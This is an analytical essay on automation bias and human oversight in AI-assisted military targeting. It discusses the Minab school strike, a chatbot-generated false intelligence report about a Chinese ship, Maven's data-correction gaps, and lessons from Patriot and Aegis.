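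Lyell and Coiera's review also suggests that difficulty in checking the output contributes to automation bias. Researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms had mostly believed that the bias appears only when people multitask. Lyell and Coiera rated how hard it was to verify the automation's output in 40 studies. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people had to make a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. Identifying an object in a blurred picture, or working out what a list of cargo implies, seems closer to diagnosis than to watching a gauge. But the evidence is limited, because few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

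### Where the data came from and how old it is

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and what people or software did to it. A system can display this record if each item has one when it enters the platform and the software keeps it when merging items. For a suspected launcher, the display might show that the picture came from a drone at 14:10 today, that the software added the "launcher" label, and that the building beside it has been listed in the database as a barracks since 2016.

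An analyst who can see the age of each piece of data knows which part of the recommendation to doubt. The drone may have filmed the vehicle an hour ago, while nobody has checked the building's database entry for ten years. If 3 per cent of the buildings in a city change use each year, about a quarter of ten-year-old entries will be wrong. The vision model's confidence score would not reflect this, because it covers only the image.

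Provenance also helps analysts count their evidence correctly. Three reports that a building is a barracks may all come from the same informant, in which case they amount to one piece of evidence. In the earlier example, two independent confirmations raised the chance that an alert was right from 16 to 94 per cent. Confirmations that only repeated the first report would have left it at 16 per cent.

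The display can hide how old information is and where it came from. If the software shows the date when someone last copied or edited an entry, a ten-year-old observation will look new. If a language model summarises 20 documents, the summary may have today's date and no link to the document that supports its most important sentence. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), outdated data was probably behind the Minab strike, and Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

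The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some support for showing provenance, since people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. But the participants could read those sources. A commander may not have access to the classified reports behind a recommendation, and an analyst may not have time to open them. Sources that nobody can open might make a recommendation more persuasive without making it easier to check.

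### Warnings about unfamiliar conditions

A system can also warn the user that a case lies outside the conditions covered by testing. Some software compares each new picture with the training data and warns the user if the difference is large. Other software runs several models on the same picture and warns the user when they disagree. Both methods can miss the cases that matter. For example, every model may classify a bus with an unusual roof rack as an ordinary launcher, in which case the models agree and the user gets no warning.

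A simpler method is to mark alerts from conditions that the test report covers poorly. If testers barely tried the detector at dusk and never in towns, the software can use the clock and the map to mark every alert that comes at dusk or from a town. The model doesn't have to detect unfamiliar conditions itself, but someone has to turn the report into rules and update them after each new test. The rules will also miss conditions nobody thought to list, such as smoke from a burning refinery.

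Such a warning should change how much weight the analyst gives to the published error rates, but it doesn't mean the label is wrong. An analyst who rejects every label that comes with a warning will throw away some correct ones, so the warning should include an instruction, such as to get a second source before forwarding the alert.

Frequent warnings soon lose their effect. If half of a unit's work is in towns, half of its alerts will carry the same warning, and analysts will learn to click past it. The unit would then do better to ask for the detector to be tested in towns, or to stop using it there until it has been tested.

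The National Academies committee wanted AI systems to make their limits visible to users. It noted that much of the research on explaining AI is for developers, and far less is for people who use AI in practice. An analyst needs to know within seconds whether to rely on a model in a particular case, while a developer can spend an afternoon finding out why it fails on roof racks.

### Making the user decide first

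All these signals work only if the analyst pays attention to them. A "cognitive forcing function" is a feature that interrupts the user's routine to make them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose how to replace an ingredient to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

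One design asked participants to decide before they saw the AI's advice, and then let them change their answer. A second made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only if they asked. The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary displays that gave the advice and an explanation straight away, and with a group that had no AI.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the ordinary displays, but the designs that reduced it most were the least popular with participants. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a "need for cognition" questionnaire. A military can order analysts to use a tool they dislike, but a tired analyst can still use it without thinking carefully, by entering "launcher" for every picture and then changing the answer whenever the machine's answer differs.

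Deciding first can also make decisions worse when the machine is better than the person, because people may defend their own answer against correct advice. This is hard to test because most reliance experiments already ask people to answer before they see the advice. To measure the effect of answering first, researchers would have to compare the final decisions of people who did so with those of people who saw the advice immediately.

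Time is the other obstacle. If an unaided judgement takes 40 seconds, making one for each of the 116 alerts takes 77 minutes. Making one for all 1,000 objects, which would also catch launchers the detector missed, takes about 11 hours. A unit could instead hide the detector's output on a random one in 20 objects until the analyst has answered. That would add about 33 minutes per 1,000 objects, keep analysts in practice, and give testers a regular sample of unaided judgements.

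The experiments by Bansal, Buçinca, Vasconcelos, Kim and their colleagues all used civilian tasks, and none was designed to study time pressure. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, but with logic puzzles. They found that time pressure changed which forms of AI assistance helped most, and that people who tended to over-rely on AI used the assistance differently from people who did not. A display that works well without time pressure may therefore be wrong for a targeting cell during an attack.

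### When more information makes things worse

Giving the operator every signal at once can leave too little time to study the picture itself. Suppose an analyst has one minute per alert and needs 40 seconds to examine the picture properly. Reading the score takes two seconds, the coloured explanation 10 and the provenance panel 15, so doing everything would take 67 seconds. An analyst who reads all three has only 33 seconds left for the picture, the one part of the work that does not depend on the detector.

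Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias appears to be associated with the mental effort a decision requires, and suggested reducing that effort. By this reasoning, a display that gives the analyst four more things to interpret could increase the bias it was meant to prevent. But if the display showed only the label, the analyst would have no way to tell a strong case from a weak one.

One compromise is to show a signal only when it should change what the analyst does. The system could show the age of the data only if it exceeds a limit, and the explanation only if the analyst asks for it. Analysts will then read the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, as people do with alarms, so the software should display "age unknown" if it can't find out how old an entry is.

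Splitting up information can also have mixed results, as it did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. A military that adds a panel to its targeting software should test the whole display with analysts working at their normal pace, because improving each panel separately does not guarantee better decisions.

### How caveats drop out on the way to the commander

The commander usually sees a report, a slide or a symbol on a map. Suppose the launcher detector gives a corrected score of 70 per cent. The analyst writes "probable launcher" in the log. The shift supervisor, who has one line for each object, writes "launcher near the barracks". By the evening briefing, the object is a red symbol on a map with 40 others, some of which analysts have confirmed with three sources.

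Losing information about uncertainty is worse when a conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. There might be a 70 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. If it is, there might be an 80 per cent chance that it belongs to the enemy, and a 75 per cent chance that it is still there. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 per cent. A commander who reads "enemy launcher at this location" would be acting on a statement that is more likely false than true, even though everything written along the way seemed reasonable.

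Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief the uncertainty in their data, or even to ask where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of what it is based on.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and defines terms of likelihood as probability ranges, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 per cent. But analysts can describe only the sources they know about. If a chatbot combines several documents into one confidently worded paragraph, the analyst has to find out which document supports which claim before they can follow the directive.

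### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN revealed that a mistake of this kind had nearly led to the armed boarding of a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

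An analyst at a special operations command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst then used AI again to turn this analysis into a formal report. The report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

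The military began preparing an interception, according to CNN passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and another source said that military planes were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI, found the chatbot's mistake, and called off the boarding. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

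Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, who accepted a wrong answer and passed it on, but it fits the commanders less well. They apparently did not know that the central claim came from a chatbot, so that can't be why they trusted it. They trusted a standard report from a human analyst, as they do every day. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless they could tell from the report that AI was involved.

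Much about the case is still unknown. Keating points out that the public does not know exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The outline of two uses of AI and a late review leaves several explanations open:

- The chatbot may have expressed doubt that disappeared when the analyst used AI to format the report, or it may have sounded certain from the start.
- It may have linked its conclusion to documents that the analyst did not open, or given no sources at all.
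- Officials may have looked again because of a routine check, because someone was suspicious, or because boarding a Chinese ship was so risky.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the formatting removed the chatbot's doubts, the military should change how analysts write reports. If the chatbot never expressed any, the military needs better confidence signals or a rule that analysts confirm its claims. And if only the risk of a clash with China prompted the second look, similar errors in less dramatic reports may be going uncaught. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its requests for comment.

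It was probably not the only such mistake. CNN's sources said there had been comparable ones before and that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI errors when they identify and select targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Nobody has published how many there were or how far they got. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to investigate this case and the Minab strike, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

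A label on the claim itself would help more than an "AI-assisted" stamp on every report that involved AI. The stamp would have been useful to the commanders in the spring of 2026, but it will mean little once analysts use AI for almost everything, including spelling. For the ship, the label might have read, "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest and signals intelligence. No analyst has confirmed this against the manifest, and there is no second source." The label would have to stay with the claim when someone copied it into a briefing, and an AI tool that formats reports should not be able to delete it.

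A commander could also require someone other than the original analyst to open the underlying documents before any aircraft takes off. That delay might mean losing a fast-moving launcher, but a cargo ship at 15 knots covers only 90 nautical miles in six hours, which leaves time to read a manifest.

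## Getting corrections into the intelligence data that the AI uses

Checking the manifest reveals a chatbot's mistake about a cargo only if the manifest is correct. If the official database lists a school as a barracks, software that reads the database perfectly will still recommend the school as a target. An analyst who checks the record will find that it supports the recommendation. Someone has to correct the record to prevent the strike.

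Suppose an imagery analyst notices a playground beside a building listed as a barracks. The analyst has to report it where the people responsible for the record will see it. Those people have to check the report and change the entry in the authoritative database, which other systems treat as correct. Every system that has copied the entry, including the targeting platform, then has to update its copy and change its output. Any strike plans already drawn up and the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack also have to be updated.

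If noticing an error, reporting it, changing the record and copying the change into the data the AI uses each succeed 90 per cent of the time, about a third of wrong records will stay in use (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). A commander can't tell which records these are, because they look the same as correct ones.

### The database behind the targets

The US military keeps its authoritative records of potential targets in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains that each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. For the school in Minab, a person familiar with the process thought the responsible agency was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.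 If analysts were just as unsure, they would not have had an obvious place to send a correction.

MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies on manual entry. Katrina Manson's June 2026 report for Bloomberg, which appeared in Russian translation as *Обо всем знали*, describes at least two databases for comments on imagery that were never connected to the official one. An analyst could record a change in one of them and reasonably believe nothing more was needed.

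Manson's sources also describe how out of date the records could get. In the mid-2010s, some target data on Syria was 10 to 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. Starting in 2017, updating several thousand old targets in North Korea took more than a year. If that means 3,000 targets in a year, staff updated about eight a day. At that rate, it would have taken about four months to update as many targets as US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, which was more than 1,000.

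The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which would use machine learning to automate more of this work. MARS is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. A more automated database should spread both corrections and mistakes faster, but it still couldn't use a note entered in a tool that isn't linked to it. A Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg says that the whole targeting system must share standardised intelligence and not depend on local databases.

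Outdated target data has caused disasters even without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which had moved a few years earlier. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures analysed by The Washington Post show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, but US databases continued to list the site as military.

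In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible targets noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. Manson's sources say the tool had no link to the official database and that the note never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one person. Staff reviewed the site many times in the following years, but nobody corrected the target record.

The Times also reported that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery. Old pictures can't be the whole explanation, though, because a clear picture from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. *Oops we did it again*, a commentary on a similar case in the Iranian town of Lamerd, suggests that the database may have drawn one big rectangle around the whole compound, and that analysts may have marked it "no change" at each routine review. A reviewer who compared a 2021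 picture with one from 2019 would have been right that nothing had changed, but would have renewed an error that was already several years old.

The no-strike list was a second safeguard that could have stopped the strike even though MIDB was wrong. The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff checked and updated that list, among other duties. They numbered about 200 before the Trump administration cut the programme, and former personnel told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of it has gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. The command's spokesman denied that only one person had been doing the work but gave no details, TribLIVE reports. It also quotes a former official as saying that updates to the no-strike list had stopped. The official added that the list was out of date even before the cuts, so the larger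 team might also have missed the school.

The Pentagon's software for developing targets also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this check on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone at Central Command ordered it.

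On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's September investigation, which was based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to that summary, Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the record for Minab. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site before the strike.

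Sources differ on how many people died. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and at least 95 wounded. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. By June the US government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base.

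### Over-reliance or a broken channel

The officials in the Pentagon review named over-reliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further. But part of the account fits automation bias. If staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, they made an omission error. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, approving it without an adequate check may have been a commission error.

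Former officials and others who spoke to Semafor blame people rather than AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound was probably on a list that humans had built up over decades. People would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. On this view, the military used too little AI at Minab, since an internet search could have found the school and Reuters did find it in Iranian business listings.

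Palantir similarly told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

None of these accounts comes from a neutral source with the full record. Semafor published in March, before the Pentagon review was finished, and its sources mostly described how targeting usually works. Military staff who say that Maven should have caught the error are shifting some of the blame to Palantir, which has a commercial reason to blame the military instead.

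Asking what would have happened without each cause gives a rough sense of how much it mattered. If the analyst's 2019 note had reached MIDB, the school would probably have come off the list years before the war, however much anyone trusted Maven. Without Maven, staff with the same list and deadline would probably still have approved the school, because they would have read the same record. Reviewers had been approving it for years. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026) reports that one Pentagon official involved in the review said the military had been confident in its intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of being too confident. Overconfidence in a database would have misled people working from a printed list too.

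So the broken channel looks like the main cause, and reliance on Maven may explain why one of the last chances to catch the error failed. How much it explains depends on unpublished facts, such as how many staff expected Maven to check the data and whether any of them worked on Minab.

This comparison favours Maven because it holds the deadline fixed, and staff could hardly have prepared so many targets so quickly without software that cut hours of work to minutes. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a commentary that attributes the error to an old MIDB record, accepts that Maven may have helped make the rush possible. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That would be undue influence through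 pace, which could have happened even if every analyst had been sceptical of Maven.

CNN's report about the bypassed alerts is harder to reconcile with over-reliance, because commanders who override a correct warning are relying on the software too little. That resembles algorithm aversion, although "expediency" suggests they accepted the risk to save time, not because they doubted the warning. Both reports could still be true. The alerts may have covered only the age of the records, while staff expected Maven to detect that a particular building had become a school. Or the commanders may have seen the alerts while the staff working in Maven did not.

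If most of the Iranian records were old, the alerts about their age may also have been too frequent for people to pay attention to them. An alert reading "a public map labels this building as a school" would have been much harder to dismiss.

Whichever account is right, Palantir did not consider it the company's job to find faults in the intelligence, while some of the staff who used Maven were counting on it to find them. A trainer could have corrected this misunderstanding with one sentence, "Maven does not check whether a record is still true", and a line on the screen could have repeated it. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the users this before the war.

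### What the military changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and contradictions, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has also added more open-source data about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

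The open-source data would probably have helped at Minab, because maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. It will help less where there is little public information, such as in a small town where a clinic that opened last month may not be on any map. An enemy could also label a missile store as a school, so when sources conflict, an analyst should look at the site before anyone removes it from the list.

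Maven can flag a contradiction only if some source contains it. Stricter refreshing addresses cases where all the databases agree but are wrong, because it requires someone to look at a recent picture of every target. But if a proper check takes an analyst 30 minutes, a list of 1,000 targets needs 500 analyst-hours, or about 63 people for an eight-hour shift. The command needs those people before the war starts, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told reporters that as early as 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill targeting jobs.

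The rule also has to bind commanders. Commanders at Minab reportedly went ahead despite a warning, and no public account of the new procedures covers whether a commander in a hurry can waive them. If commanders can, rushing may lead to the same result again, even with better software.

### Why Maven still cannot correct the source

Maven cannot change the authoritative databases it reads from. If it flags a school that MIDB lists as a barracks, an analyst can take the school off today's target list, but the MIDB record stays wrong until the responsible agency changes it. A planner who starts from MIDB next year may put the school on a new list. A flag that stays inside Maven would have the same weakness as the 2019 note, which was correct but was stored in the wrong system.

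If Maven could edit MIDB directly, it might misread an image and change a hospital's entry to "barracks", and every system that uses MIDB would then receive the error as official fact. Maven might later read its own edit back and treat it as confirmation. These risks are good reasons to have a person approve each change, as long as that person receives the request and has time to review it.

A safer design would turn each flag into a request to the agency that maintains the record, with a named recipient and a deadline. The analyst who raised the flag would get an answer. Until then, every system that uses the record would show that the request was open, and planners could not use the target without a commander's explicit approval. The 2019 analyst would have learned within weeks that the record was still wrong, and could have complained.

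The agencies could receive more requests than they can answer quickly. If software checks 20,000 records and queries 5 per cent of them, the agencies receive 1,000 requests. At the rate assumed for North Korea, eight a day, answering them would take about four months, while many legitimate targets stayed on hold. The agencies would have to start with the most important records, such as those for targets in current strike plans or sites near homes and schools.

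In July 2026, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal ways analysts have to report concerns about a target and what happens to the target after they do (Kaine, 2026). His questions show how little outsiders know about the existing procedure. The answers would show whether the 2019 analyst used the wrong tool or had no suitable tool available.

### A second layer of reliance

The new checks could also lead staff to rely too much on Maven to catch bad data. Before the Minab strike, some staff wrongly assumed that Maven would flag bad data, which reportedly contributed to the strike. Maven now does flag some, so staff have more reason to assume that data it hasn't flagged is correct.

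Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list have seriously wrong records, and reviewers working without the new checks catch half of them, leaving 10. The table shows how many errors would remain with the checks, assuming reviewers correctly resolve every flag and still catch half of the errors the software misses.

| What reviewers do | Software finds 80% of wrong records | Software finds 40% of wrong records |
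|---|---|---|
| Still review every target | 2 errors remain | 6 errors remain |
| Review only flagged targets | 4 errors remain | 12 errors remain |

Good software reduces errors even if reviewers become lazy, but with poor software, lazy reviewers leave more errors than there were before anyone added the checks. The same software could be good in one place and poor in another, finding 80 per cent of wrong records in a city that public maps cover well and 40 per cent in a rural district. Staff who learned to trust it in the city would then trust it too much in the countryside.

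The assumption about missed errors is also optimistic, because software and reviewers will tend to miss the same sites, such as a school with no sign, playground or map entry. In the worst case, reviewers catch none of the errors that the software misses, and reviewing every target is no better than reviewing only the flagged ones.

The display can discourage this kind of reliance by showing what the software checked, for example "no contradiction found in a picture from last week and two public maps". As with the launcher detector, analysts could judge a random sample of records without seeing the software's result, to estimate how many wrong records it misses.

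### Whether the repair works

Neither Central Command nor Palantir appears to have published any results from the changes, such as how many wrong records Maven has flagged or how many of those reached MIDB as corrections. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence will cause deadly errors. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry into the strike.

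The closest public evidence concerns a much earlier version of Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed US strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that the first military AI there reduced civilian harm. This is weak evidence about the checks that Palantir added after Minab.

Central Command could test the new checks without waiting for another war. It could take 200 records that agencies have corrected since 2020, restore the old versions in a separate copy of Maven, and mix them with 2,000 records known to be right. The 200 should include the old record for the school in Minab. One group of analysts would review the records with the new checks and another without them, both at the pace of the first day of the Iran war. Central Command could then compare how many wrong records each group caught, how many valid targets each rejected, and how often analysts overlooked an error because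 Maven had not flagged it.

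## Reports from the field to developers and testers

Correcting a database doesn't fix errors that the software itself makes. If a launcher detector mistakes buses for launchers at dusk, the analysts who use it every evening are well placed to notice, but they can't retrain it, so their reports have to reach a developer or tester who can.

### What each channel captures

A written problem report can include details that no automatic record would, such as the roof racks on the mislabelled buses and the sun behind them. But an analyst who believed a wrong label has nothing to report, so these reports rarely capture commission errors. People also stop reporting faults once they find a way around them. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes sailors who regularly disabled the touch screen of their ship's navigation system to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and who ignored fault messages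 because the display was hard to read. The US Navy surveyed its crews about the system only after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

An engineer who works beside a unit can see such workarounds and ask about them. But the engineer will mostly hear about what frustrates users, such as a confusing menu, and a wrong label doesn't frustrate users who believe it. This kind of contact is also hard to provide for a whole military. One engineer for every 20 of Maven's 100,000 users would mean 5,000 engineers.

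Exercises can reveal errors that participants never notice, because the organisers know which vehicles are launchers and can count the wrong labels the analysts passed on and the launchers they missed. However, an exercise can be too easy. When the Navy tested its Aegis air-defence system in the 1980s, threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the range shortly before a test event. Ding cites a government audit that found crews could deduce the general direction, timing and type of the threats. The crews probably looked more alert in these tests than they would have been in ordinary operations at sea.

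Usage logs cover every user and take little effort to collect. They can show how long an analyst looked at a picture, whether the analyst opened the source data, and when someone switched the detector off, but not why. If an analyst spent eight seconds on a label, the picture may have been clear or the analyst may have been tired.

Developers can use clicks to accept or reject a recommendation as marks for the model, but a rejection doesn't show what was wrong. Asking for that detail can discourage corrections. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who had to supply the right answer whenever they marked an AI label as wrong made fewer corrections and missed more errors than those who didn't, although they also changed fewer labels that were already right. A targeting system could instead let analysts reject a label with one click and leave the details to someone else.

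### Maven's exercises with the 18th Airborne Corps

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps combined several of these channels when it helped develop Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this work, based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to one exercise in June 2023. In the exercise series, Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised finding, identifying, prioritising and striking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets.

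Development followed a 90-day cycle of building, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the exercises. Field engineers from the companies worked alongside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted which features they found useful or frustrating. Palantir's engineers also deployed abroad with the corps. One contractor, ECS Federal, brought in and dropped software companies, sometimes giving two the same task to see whose approach was better. Another, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests.

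When the soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it for different conditions. Probasco thinks contact between soldiers and developers probably also led to the intuitive interface and to a workflow that fits the corps's standard procedures. The soldiers also changed how they used the algorithms. One had initially said that the technology didn't work. With experience, operators came to use the algorithms but switched them off when they noticed accuracy falling. That is close to calibrated reliance, although a few anecdotes can't show how common it was.

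The soldiers could respond only to errors they noticed, and Probasco reports no measure of how often they accepted wrong labels. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project as corps commander, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones. This left the team free to change direction, and it produced the well-known comparison between Maven's 20 people and the 2,000 in the Iraq war's targeting cell. But over-reliance would also make targeting look more efficient, because analysts who accept every label work faster and fewer of them are needed.

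Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. In a cell of 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. The quality of those decisions would depend on how many errors people catch in that time. Probasco deliberately left out details of a system that was in operational use, so the Army or MORSE may have unpublished figures on those errors.

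### Ding's argument about software and accidents

Ding argues that developers of most military software get feedback from operators far too late. Under the traditional "waterfall" model, the military writes detailed requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is expensive. Ding thinks this makes accidents more likely because it produces confusing displays, hides faults that only appear in real use, and leaves known faults unrepaired.

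His example of a poor display is the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. Operators had to work out the change themselves during combat by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalled that after the contractor had written the software requirements, the Navy came back for a single meeting of a few hours.

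In 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the Patriot air-defence system that should have intercepted the missile contributed to the deaths. The error made the system's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had developed a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long without restarting it. Talking to a Patriot crew might have corrected that assumption.

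Ding contrasts these cases with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops its tools in short cycles with their users. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the unit's flight-planning tool began to fail because of the number of flights. Within 12 hours, the engineers had made several fixes based on users' feedback, after testing them in a separate copy of the system.

The usual explanations of such accidents focus on what happens after a system enters service. According to "normal accidents" theory, complex systems with little slack will sometimes fail whatever anyone does. According to research on "high reliability organisations", experienced crews and a good safety culture can prevent most failures. Ding accepts that both explain part of what happened, but he cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are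 made at the concept stage, before any crew is trained.

Ding's cases show convincingly that design choices can set operators up to fail. They are weaker evidence that short development cycles are safer overall, because he chose three accidents under the waterfall model and one success with short cycles. To judge that, we would also need to know how many waterfall systems never had an accident and how many quickly developed ones did. Ding acknowledges that Kessel Run's success covers a single mission and that a failure there would have been less deadly. He also notes that the Pentagon tends to promote faster development for its efficiency rather than its safety, which is consistent with how the 18th Airborne Corps measured its progress.

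### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them, and both can fire without a human order in their most automatic setting. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy gave more of the work to people, and several qualified sailors helped identify a radar track. The Georgetown paper calls the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human.

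Both approaches ended in disaster at least once, as the table shows.

| Incident | What the system did | What people did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, March 2003 (two dead) | Patriot classified it as a missile that homes in on radars | The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired | Over-reliance |
| US F-16, March 2003 (no casualties) | Patriot's radar locked on to the aircraft | The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it | Neither, on the Patriot crew's part |
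| US Navy F/A-18, about a week later (one dead) | Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist | An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and Patriot fired automatically | Over-reliance, mixed with confusion about the system's mode |
| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 (290 dead) | Aegis supplied correct data on a climbing airliner | The crew reported a descending fighter and fired | Acting against correct output |

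The Tornado shootdown is the clearest example of automation bias. According to Ding, testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. The crew therefore trusted Patriot when it classified the Tornado as a missile.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains the more complicated F/A-18 case in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. When radar interference produced the false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so Patriot fired. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the order would cause this.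 A display of each battery's mode might have prevented the launch, whereas a warning not to trust Patriot's classifications would not have.

The Vincennes crew acted against correct data, but they may not have registered it. Ding describes evidence that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number during the encounter and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on an aircraft that was descending. If so, they believed the computer's answer without knowing it was about a different plane, which is a failure of communication between machine and operator more than algorithm aversion.

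We also can't conclude much about the two services' cultures from so few incidents, 15 years apart. Part of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism is a warning in a 1991 training manual that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned.

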